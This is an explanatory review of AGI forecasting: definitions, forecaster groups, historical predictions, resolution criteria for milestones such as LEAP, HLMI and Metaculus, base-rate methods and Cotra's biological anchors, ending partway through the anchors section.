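# Forecasting when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and testing near-term predictions about autonomous agents

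## What is being forecast, and by whom

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Forecasters differ on exactly what qualifies, and it becomes harder to tell whether AI qualifies as it gets closer. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Ord (2026) compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can plan for the cloud, but when they reach the first thin mist they disagree about whether they are inside it yet. An article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that the best existing systems already count as AGI. Ord and the forecasters who still put AGI in the future use a somewhat more demanding definition.

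### Models, agents and benchmarks

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules that a person wrote. Developers run large amounts of data through the model and adjust billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. On its own, it takes in text, and often images, and produces text.

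An AI agent is a model given tools and a goal, which it pursues over many steps with little or no human direction. Ordinary software runs the model in a loop. The software gives the model the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a payment account. The model writes out which tool to use and how, the software carries out the instruction and returns the result, and the model picks its next step. An agent repairing a faulty program might search the files, edit one, run the tests, read the error message and edit again. An agent's autonomy is how much it does and decides without a person approving each step. Long jobs are hard for agents partly because an early mistake can spoil later steps.

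A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models with one another and with people. One well-known example, MMLU, tests knowledge in 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, against roughly 90% for human experts. Those figures come from *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of its text, and the human researchers directed and checked it. MMLU then stopped being very useful because the leading models had similar scores just below the top. GPT-4 could also guess a missing answer option 57% of the time, which suggests that its training data may have included the test. Forecasters give benchmark scores less weight for reasons like these, but they disagree about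 how much less.

### A spread of dates

People in the field call their forecasts timelines. A timeline is a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive, with some probability left for the distant future or never. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived. The quartiles are the dates for 25% and 75%, and an 80% interval runs from the 10% date to the 90% date. The mode is the most likely year.

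The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but can arrive arbitrarily late, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and followed by a long tail, which makes the median later than the mode. Ord gives the example of a distribution that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster well known for early dates, held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

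The same distribution put 28% on the current US presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. If the current term ends in January 2029 with no such AI and no other news, rescaling the remaining 72% to 100% raises the next term's share from 35% to about 49% and moves the median from 2030 to around the start of 2033. A forecaster can therefore move a date years later without changing any assumption.

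*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing people within the year 2027. That was the group's most likely year, or mode, and their medians were later. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new model's output and reported that the forecast had moved much later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had in fact moved from 2028 to December 2030.

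Ord's median forecast for the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform civilisation is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. The argument for such a wide interval is that equally well-informed people disagree, so anyone with a narrow distribution has to assume that nearly all of the others are mistaken. This is a good argument against certainty, but a much weaker basis for choosing the median.

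### Capability, permission and use

Forecasters use "AGI" for three different dates, and many disagreements about timelines come from that. For example, an AI system that can audit a company's accounts as well as a good auditor would first exist, probably inside the firm that built it. Later, the firm would release it and the law would let it sign audits. Later still, most companies would have reorganised their bookkeeping around it.

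Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between a capability's existence, its deployment in products and its measurable effect on society. Computer scientists usually forecast when a capability will exist, while economists usually forecast its effect on society. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right.

Permission should be considered separately from capability, because a lack of permission can keep AI from doing work it does well. Ord discusses the milestone of AI that can replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and wonders whether the last 1% might stay with people because of legal responsibility or personal relationships. A forecaster who takes that wording literally has to predict the law as well as what AI can do. Developers may also delay the use of a capable system by keeping it to themselves for strategic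 reasons.

It is harder to predict how long wide use will take, because the precedents conflict. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, though opening an account requires much less change than reorganising a business.

In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by a careers-advice organisation, describes the difference as puzzling, because an occupation is just a set of tasks. The respondents may have pictured a world where people still want human priests, or they may not have considered the two questions together. Either way, the 69-year gap is too sensitive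 to wording to serve as an estimate of how long adoption takes.

Writers who worry about losing control of AI add further dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and the time until effects are visible in the physical world.

### Who makes the forecasts

AI researchers know the technology, and surveys reach thousands of them. But few have practice at forecasting, and people who expect a field to succeed are more likely to join it. Even so, their recent errors have tended to be predicting progress too late. In 2022 they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, but it could do so by 2024 at the latest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the institute's standing panel, which puts the same questions to AI experts,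 superforecasters and members of the public over three years.

Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on short-term political and economic questions. They have little to gain from hype. But many know little about AI, and skill at predicting next year's election may not carry over to an event without precedent. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the late 2040s. 80,000 Hours notes that some of their other forecasts, on the growth of computing power, have already proved wrong.

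Leaders of AI companies have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but predicting early dates also helps them raise money and recruit staff. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was most likely to come in 2026 or 2027. 80,000 Hours thinks leaders like Amodei have been too optimistic but more accurate about recent progress than most others, and expects their predictions to come true perhaps a few years late.

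Modelling groups, such as the AI Futures Project and the research organisation Epoch AI, write their assumptions down as equations or trend lines so that critics can challenge them one at a time. Few outsiders have tried to reproduce the results, which often depend on a handful of numbers that nobody knows well. Even careful modellers can be surprised by new evidence. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that their most aggressive distribution, less than three months old, had assigned a probability of under 4% to the speed-up in AI progress that they now inferred from outside evidence.

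Prediction markets such as Manifold and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus pool many people's judgements and respond to news within days. Each question needs a rule for settling it, and Sarma and colleagues argue that this narrows the target and probably makes the forecast dates earlier. Such a rule can also have the opposite effect, since Metaculus's AGI question requires robotic skills that many definitions leave out. In real-money markets on distant events, a bet on 2045 ties up the stake until then, and trading is thin enough that a wealthy trader could move the price.

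Large technology companies also make an implicit forecast by spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. But these are often the same firms that predict AGI soon, and some may be spending mainly because they fear a rival will build it first. Forecasters also read each other's work and move in the same circles, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

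### The record since the 1950s

Artificial intelligence research began with confident predictions. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. By 1962 Good expected machines to take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 his date in a closely related forecast was about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the 1978 date.

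Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, checked the original texts and found that later writers have exaggerated some of the early forecasts. Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". But in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as face-to-face service, so he was already separating what machines could do from what they would be used for in practice. In the most extravagant quotation of the period, Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, promises human-level intelligence in three to eight years. The quotation comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article full of errors, and Minsky denied saying it.

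Not everyone was optimistic. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them later than that. After about 1973, as funding fell and early demonstrations led to nothing larger, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s mostly involved narrow commercial programs.

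Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier overall during the 2020s. The median on Metaculus fell from about 2070, as forecast in 2020, to about 2033 in early 2026. The median in the survey of researchers moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his forecast from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. But the forecasting company FutureSearch found that most of the forecasters it follows moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

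There is little evidence for the old objection that experts always put AGI 15 to 25 years away, and Muehlhauser's history fits it badly because there were long periods when few experts gave a date. Still, 2047 was 24 years away when the researchers gave that date, so the survey cannot refute the objection, although a forecast of two or three years can.

As of late 2026, the forecasts' central dates range from 2027 to about 2050. At the early end, Lifland and colleagues all expect AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

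### Predictions that settle within months

A median forecast of 2047 may take decades to check, and even then one event is little evidence of whether 50% was the right probability for that date. A prediction that an agent will finish a certain kind of job by next spring can be checked next spring, and a forecaster can make dozens of such predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario ten months after publishing it. They found that measured quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

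A few AGI forecasts cover a short enough period to test directly. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* predicts that this forecast will be clearly falsified by mid-2027. It adds that the forecast could be hard to judge because Anthropic's statements leave unclear how likely it considered this outcome, and because its most powerful systems might not be public when the date comes.

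Near-term results are imperfect evidence about when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast faster gains on benchmarks. But someone can expect rapid gains and think they mean little. Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045, differ crucially on how much such gains mean, so another high score would not settle their argument. Evidence that agents can reliably finish work people pay for, or handle money without losing it, would bear on it much more directly.

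## Defining the event so that a forecast can be settled

Nobody can score an AGI forecast until someone decides whether AGI has arrived. Forecasters call the written rule for that decision the resolution criteria. A good rule specifies what to measure, what threshold must be met, who decides and by what date, but several of the best-known AGI milestones have no designated judge.

Whether AGI has arrived can depend on the definition used, even when everyone accepts the same evidence. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to test the claim that existing AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. Three other families did not support it, and judging it by definitions based on replacing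 labour would require evidence about jobs. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so someone else might get somewhat different results.

### Seven milestones side by side

The table condenses seven definitions that forecasters use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the wording for Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and Lifland and colleagues gave the wording for Superhuman AI Researcher in November. The last row is Metaculus' *When will the first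 general AI system be devised*, for which the community estimate in December 2026 was April 2030.

| Milestone | What has to be true | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (LEAP) | An AI system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it costs at most 5 times as much as the equivalent human labour. | More than half of the LEAP panel, before 2100 |
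| HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Nobody |
| Full automation of labour | For every occupation, "machines could be built" that would do the work to a higher standard and at a lower cost than people | Nobody |
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Nobody, though the company's preference is the test |
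| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Nobody, though the company's preference is the test |
| TED-AI | An AI equals or beats the best human experts at "virtually all cognitive tasks" | Nobody |
| AGI (Metaculus) | One unified system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a complicated model car, averages 90% on MMLU and solves 90% of interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, at the first attempt | Whichever comes first of a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote of three people |

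LEAP's definition is the most careful of the seven. It measures AI against human performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise as workers get help from AI. Its cost limit excludes a system that can do the work only at enormous expense. A forecast using this definition could still be settled late if a developer kept its best system off the market.

The word "every" in the definition could delay settlement much longer. Suppose testers gave an AI 20 tasks from each of 50 occupations and required it to complete at least 18, or 90%, in each. Even if its true success rate were 95% in every occupation, it would have about a 92% chance of passing in any one of them and only about a 2% chance of passing in all 50.

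People who cite the LEAP forecast can also change the event by accident. The median date of 2050 is conditional on the panel voting at some point that AGI exists, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. Together, the two figures give about a 40% chance of such a vote by 2050, and the chance does not pass 50% until the late 2050s. A footnote in the same article summarises AGI as AI that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher human standard than the 90th percentile but does not require the AI to pass in every occupation.

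HLMI covers "every task", including physical ones, so a single task that machines can't do could delay it indefinitely. Full automation of labour could be declared too early, because it requires only that machines "could be built", and an optimist can argue that they could before anyone has built them. Neither milestone has a judge, because Grace and colleagues wanted to collect opinions and had no plan to settle bets. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which tried to grade the narrower milestones in an earlier survey from 2016, calls it "hard and subjective" to determine when AI first achieved something.

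The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines TED-AI more exactly, as a system that could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them with half of the country's AI computing power. No one is likely to run that test. Lifland and colleagues also describe TED-AI more loosely, as AI that can automate all white-collar work, which would come later than automating 95% of remote jobs if the last 5% are hard. The project has largely replaced the word "AGI" with such milestones, although it labels TED-AI "AGI" in charts of its own past forecasts.

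The Metaculus question has concrete criteria, but they could settle it too early or too late. Manifold's prediction market *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which mirrors the question, preserves the full rules. A confident statement from a developer is enough to settle the question, and developers may gain from making one. But a system could do almost all office work and still fail to assemble the model car. It could also fail the Turing test because its developer had trained it to refuse certain requests, and a refusal would show a judge that it was a machine.

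The wording has also changed. The mirror requires at least 75% on every MMLU subject as well as the 90% average, while Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, a copy of the page from March 2026, requires only the average. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, but this play-money market has so few traders that the figure reflects little more than a handful of opinions.

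### Why two similar questions gave 2047 and 2116

Different people produced the two medians, 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation of labour, so the gap does not show researchers contradicting themselves, as writers sometimes suggest. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 1,714 respondents dated HLMI and 774 dated full automation of labour. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have held much the same views.

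The two forecasts are also in the wrong order. Since an occupation is a set of tasks, HLMI should arrive no earlier than full automation of labour. Yet respondents put HLMI more than 60 years earlier in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, considers the possible explanations and finds none completely satisfactory.

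Wording probably accounts for most of the gap, and the questions asked before the definitions may matter most. The HLMI group first gave dates for four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry, while the labour group gave dates for four whole occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher. The labour group then had to think of an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, so they already had the hardest case in mind when they reached the main question.

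The essay's best guess is that the two groups understood "task" differently. Respondents may have thought of a task as narrow and well specified, or as purely mental work, whereas an occupation includes vague responsibilities and physical skill. The existing data could test part of this. If respondents who happened to be given harder tasks to date also gave later dates for HLMI, the examples influenced their answers.

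Another difference in wording seems less important: only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". This could explain the gap if the labour group expected a disaster to set research back by decades, but according to the essay, most respondents probably didn't read closely enough for the clause to matter.

**Deployment** should account for none of the gap, because Grace and colleagues told both groups to "Think feasibility, not adoption." It probably accounts for some of it anyway. A research review by Sarma and colleagues misreads the labour estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, and respondents hurrying through a long survey could have made the same mistake. But adoption can't plausibly explain the whole gap, because respondents would have had to expect employers to keep paying people for about 70 years to do work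 that machines could do better and more cheaply.

Inconsistent answers explain the size of the gap between the two milestones better than its direction. Half of each group gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. Respondents put HLMI 17 years away in the first format and 34 in the second. The difference in format cannot have caused the gap between the milestones, since both questions used both formats, but it shows that many respondents had no settled date in mind.

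The method of combining the answers may then have widened the gap. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave probabilities for no more than about 50 years ahead. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, and every curve eventually reaches 100%, so even someone who thought full automation might never happen contributed a date to the average. The essay treats 2116 as "maybe never", which seems about as much as the survey can support.

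No one has worked out how much of the 69-year gap between the two dates each cause explains. Until a survey asks the same people both questions, anyone citing this one should give both dates and the wording of the question that produced each.

### Three ways to settle a question

A benchmark threshold is the easiest way to settle a question, because anyone can look up a score. But the forecaster has to choose the threshold before anyone knows what a system that reaches it will be like. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. More recently, the investor Benaich (2026) wrote in *State of AI Report 2026* that benchmarks designed to last for years were nearing their ceilings within months. A question based on one of them can settle long before any system has the capability the benchmark was supposed to represent. It can also stay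 open indefinitely if researchers stop running an old test on new systems.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as AI that at least matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It describes tasks instead of relying on fixed sets of questions, so that a system can't pass just by mastering one dataset. The disadvantage is that two graders may give the same system different scores.

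AGI can also be defined by a clear financial threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft have reportedly treated it as AI that can generate $100 billion. Accountants could check whether a system had met that threshold, but *A Definition of AGI* objects that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can also generate billions.

A question that relies on a benchmark also has to name the version, because the trend can differ between versions. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project switched to a new version of the benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and the trend was faster on the new version.

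A vote of experts can take account of things that no benchmark covers. But forecasting the vote is different from forecasting the event. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through an example about whether AI progress will be "rapid" by 2030. Let *p* be the probability of rapid progress, *h* the chance that the panel recognises it, and *f* the chance that the panel sees rapid progress when there was none. Then:

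P(panel votes "rapid") = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

With *p* = 23%, *h* = 90% and *f* = 20%, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance should put the chance of a "rapid" vote at about 36%, more than one and a half times as high. The two probabilities are equal only if the panel makes no mistakes or its mistakes cancel out.

Respondents to the actual LEAP question instead had to predict what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, then corrected the text after titotal and another reader objected. At least one respondent admitted misreading the question.

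The institute replied that it wants to score its forecasters, and that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It also trusts a panel more than any one member. Those are good reasons to ask about the vote, but titotal's proposal is better because it would also ask people for their own probability, while scoring only the prediction about the panel.

Another problem with a vote on AGI is that it may take place decades after the forecast. The current LEAP programme runs for three years, but its AGI question runs until 2100. Someone would have to keep choosing the panel's members and convening them, and an expert in 2050 may understand the same words differently.

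A company's own preference is useful evidence because the company has money at stake. Managers who would rather give up their engineers than their AI have presumably considered reliability, cost and the small parts of the job that a benchmark leaves out. But they rarely have to choose, because a company can use both and will do so for as long as the engineers add anything. It could pass the point that defines Automated Coder without laying anyone off, and without outsiders learning that it had.

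A company's preference can also change for reasons unrelated to the AI's ability. Engineers who have worked with AI for years may get worse at working without it, which makes the human-only option less attractive even if the AI has not improved. Conversely, severance pay could make a company keep engineers it no longer needs.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 version of Automated Coder avoids the first of these effects. It requires an AI that, using 5% of a present-day project's computing power, would let the project move as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI. This keeps the comparison fixed, but only a controlled experiment could show whether an AI meets the definition. Asking the company is easier, though Aguilera Briones warns against relying on a judge who profits from a particular answer.

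### "AGI 2027"

The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine predictions for the coming year. One of them, in full, is "AGI 2027." It comes with no definition, and Benaich's launch essay explains three of the nine predictions but not this one.

Other entries on the list are much easier to settle. One is that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a dispute rule assigning liability for purchases by AI agents, which a grader can check by reading the rules. Another is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led model research when both have the same time and computing power. The second prediction needs more detail, but it comes close to a public test of Superhuman AI Researcher.

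Two honest graders could disagree about whether the same system fulfilled the forecast "AGI 2027". A system that did office work superbly but could not control a robot might qualify under LEAP's definition but would fail the Metaculus criteria. The report's graders had this problem with an earlier prediction, that agents would make a "meaningful scientific discovery". They marked it partly right because people disagreed about how significant the reported discoveries were.

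The deadline for "AGI 2027" is also unclear. The 2026 edition came out before the US elections in November, so its graders could not fully settle a prediction about them. If the next edition appears at the same time of year, the graders will have to judge "AGI 2027" before 2027 ends.

### A checklist and a rewritten question

Most of the faults above are easy to fix before anyone has made a forecast. The items on judges and on changes to the wording draw on Aguilera Briones, whose framework includes an audit of who writes and certifies a definition and who can revise it.

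- Is the system a single product or a combination, and which tools may it use?
- Does the system have to exist, be on sale or be in wide use?
- Which tasks count, does that include physical work, and how will testers choose a sample?
- Which people set the standard, in which year, and may they use AI?
- How much may the system cost to run?
- Who decides, do they gain from either answer, and who replaces them if they leave?
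- When does the question close, when is the decision due, and what happens if the evidence is missing?
- Who can change the wording? (Ideally nobody. A new wording should be a new question.)
- How could the answer be yes without the event, or no despite it?

Here is "AGI 2027" as a question that someone could settle:

> Will a company have an AI system on general sale by 31 December 2027 that can do nearly all non-physical work to a professional standard? Testers pick 50 non-physical occupations at random from the US government's list and collect 20 real assignments from each, which they keep private until the test. One AI system does all 1,000 with its standard tools and no human help. Experienced professionals do the same assignments without AI. Judges from each occupation decide whether an employer should accept each piece of work as finished, without knowing who did it. The answer is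 yes if they accept at least 900 of the AI's assignments, including at least 10 of the 20 in every occupation, and the AI costs no more than 5 times the professionals' pay. Three named adjudicators with no financial interest in an AI company announce the result by 30 June 2028. If nobody has run the test by then, the question is void.

The 900 is a total across all occupations because of the sampling problem with "every". The lower limit of 10 still excludes a system that is useless in some professions. Judges accept or reject each piece of work instead of choosing between the AI's work and a professional's, because an AI exactly as good as the professionals would win only about half of those comparisons.

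The test would be expensive, so forecasters should not rely on it until someone has agreed to pay for it. It also consists of separate assignments, whereas many jobs involve responsibilities that last for months, so the answer could be yes before any AI could hold one of those jobs.

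## Base rates and computing-power estimates

Once a question has a clear rule for settling it, a forecaster needs a starting probability. One source is a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Another is an estimate of how much computing power AGI would need and when a developer could afford it. Neither depends much on what current AI systems can do, so a forecaster can work out both first and then adjust for current systems.

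### The rule of succession

AGI has never happened, so dividing successes by attempts gives a base rate of zero, however few the attempts. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace solved a similar problem, which was to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far.

For AGI, each year of research counts as a trial with the same unknown chance *q* of success. Laplace's method starts by treating every value of *q* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so after *n* failures each value of *q* gets a weight proportional to (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which favours low values. The weighted average of *q* is the chance that the next trial succeeds:

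∫ *q*(1 − *q*)ⁿ d*q* ÷ ∫ (1 − *q*)ⁿ d*q* = 1/(*n* + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

AI research began as a field at Dartmouth College in 1956, so 70 years had passed without AGI by 2026. The rule of succession therefore puts the chance of AGI in the next year at 1/72. The chance of ten more years without AGI is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81, so the chance of AGI within ten years is 10/81, or 12.3%.

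That figure is too high, because the method gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and with one-month trials it rises to 99%.

### Starting from a lower first-trial probability

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, kept the method but replaced the initial 50% with a much lower probability of success on the first trial, based on how long other ambitious projects have taken. The report defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

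If the first-trial probability is *p*, the chance of success in the next trial after *n* failures is 1/(1/*p* + *n*). Multiplying the chances of failure as before gives:

P(success within *k* more years) = 1 − (1/*p* + *n* − 1)/(1/*p* + *n* + *k* − 1)

| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance within the next 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 12.3% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
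| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |

Another choice in the formula is how quickly failures should lower the estimate. Davidson also tried a version in which each failure counts double, but for *p* = 1/300 this made less than one percentage point of difference to the chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson chose *p* by comparing AGI with several kinds of achievement. Eleven successful scientific and technological efforts took a median of 75 years. Because that list leaves out failures, Davidson put the chance of AGI within the first 100 years of research at about 25%, which implies *p* = 1/300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been rare enough to suggest a value below 1/130. Notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in any given year. The data on conjectures are the best of the three, but proving a theorem is probably the least similar to building AGI.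 Davidson considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value.

If the yearly chance of AGI starts at *p* = 1/300, seventy years of failure lower it only to 1/370. So someone who expects AGI to be far off because of the field's long record of failure is mostly relying on a prior belief that it would be very hard.

The table also shows how strong the remaining evidence must be. To get from 2.6% to a 50% chance of AGI by 2036, a forecaster has to think the remaining evidence is about 37 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Starting from Laplace's 12.3%, the evidence has to be only about 7 times as likely.

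Davidson deliberately left out how close AI already was to the goal, and thought in 2021 that this made the near-term estimates too high. In 2026 it probably makes them too low, since AI agents can do many long tasks that they couldn't do then. The assumption that every year has the same chance of success is less of a problem than it seems. Davidson also simulated a model in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. Its yearly chances started much lower, but after about 50 years they were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

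### Counting researchers or computing power instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for measuring research, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as one trial. The number of researchers grew by about 4.3% a year in a typical American research field and, judging by growth in published papers, by about 11% a year in AI. At these rates, a year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field.

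In these terms, the 64 years from 1956 to 2020 count as about 159 failed trials, and the 16 years to 2036 count as about 40 more trials. With *p* = 1/300, the formula gives about an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, compared with 4% when a trial is a calendar year.

Davidson's third unit was a 1% increase in the computing power, or compute, used for the largest training run so far. Compute per dollar had grown by 11 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) since 1956. Because spending had also risen, the largest run used about 18 orders of magnitude more compute than one dollar could buy in 1956. Davidson expected the largest run to grow by another three to six orders of magnitude by 2036, depending on whether it then cost $100 million or $100 billion.

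These were Davidson's estimates, made from the position at the end of 2020, of the chance of AGI by 2036:

| One trial is | Low | Central | High | High, counting only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column excludes most of the past failures by starting the count in about 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. Davidson's central estimate for compute already gives half the weight to a late start. The weighted average of all the versions, with a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, gave a probability of AGI of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Other settings that Davidson found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

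The choice of unit matters so much because the formula depends only on the number of trials that have failed, the number still to come and the first-trial probability. A fast-growing unit puts more trials into the next decade. But using compute as the unit assumes that compute drives AI progress, and a base rate was supposed to avoid such assumptions.

### The biological anchors forecast of 2020

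*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) based its forecast on that theory. TAI stands for transformative AI, which Cotra defined as software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Strictly, the forecast was for the year when a developer could afford to train such a system. It became the best-known forecast of its kind. Its method has five steps.

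Cotra first estimated how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 algorithms. Nobody had built such a model, so Cotra used the human brain as the example of a general intelligence and considered six ways, called biological anchors, to estimate the computation that had gone into producing the brain.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10²⁴ operations. Because AI learns less efficiently than a child, Cotra multiplied this by 1,000 to get 10²⁷. Cotra also ruled out amounts of compute so cheap that some company would already have succeeded with them, which raised the median to about 10²⁸.

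The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds by 10²⁵ operations a second, and got 10⁴¹ operations.

Three more anchors start from a neural network somewhat larger than the brain and multiply three quantities:

training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points

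The second quantity, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and this range was the largest source of uncertainty. For example, a model that runs at 10¹⁶ operations a second, with a horizon of one year (about 3 × 10⁷ seconds) and one data point for each of its 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), would take about 10³⁸ operations to train, which is also Cotra's median for long horizons. The genome anchor keeps the long horizon but needs much less data, because it gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

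| Anchor | Median compute needed (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | – | 10% |

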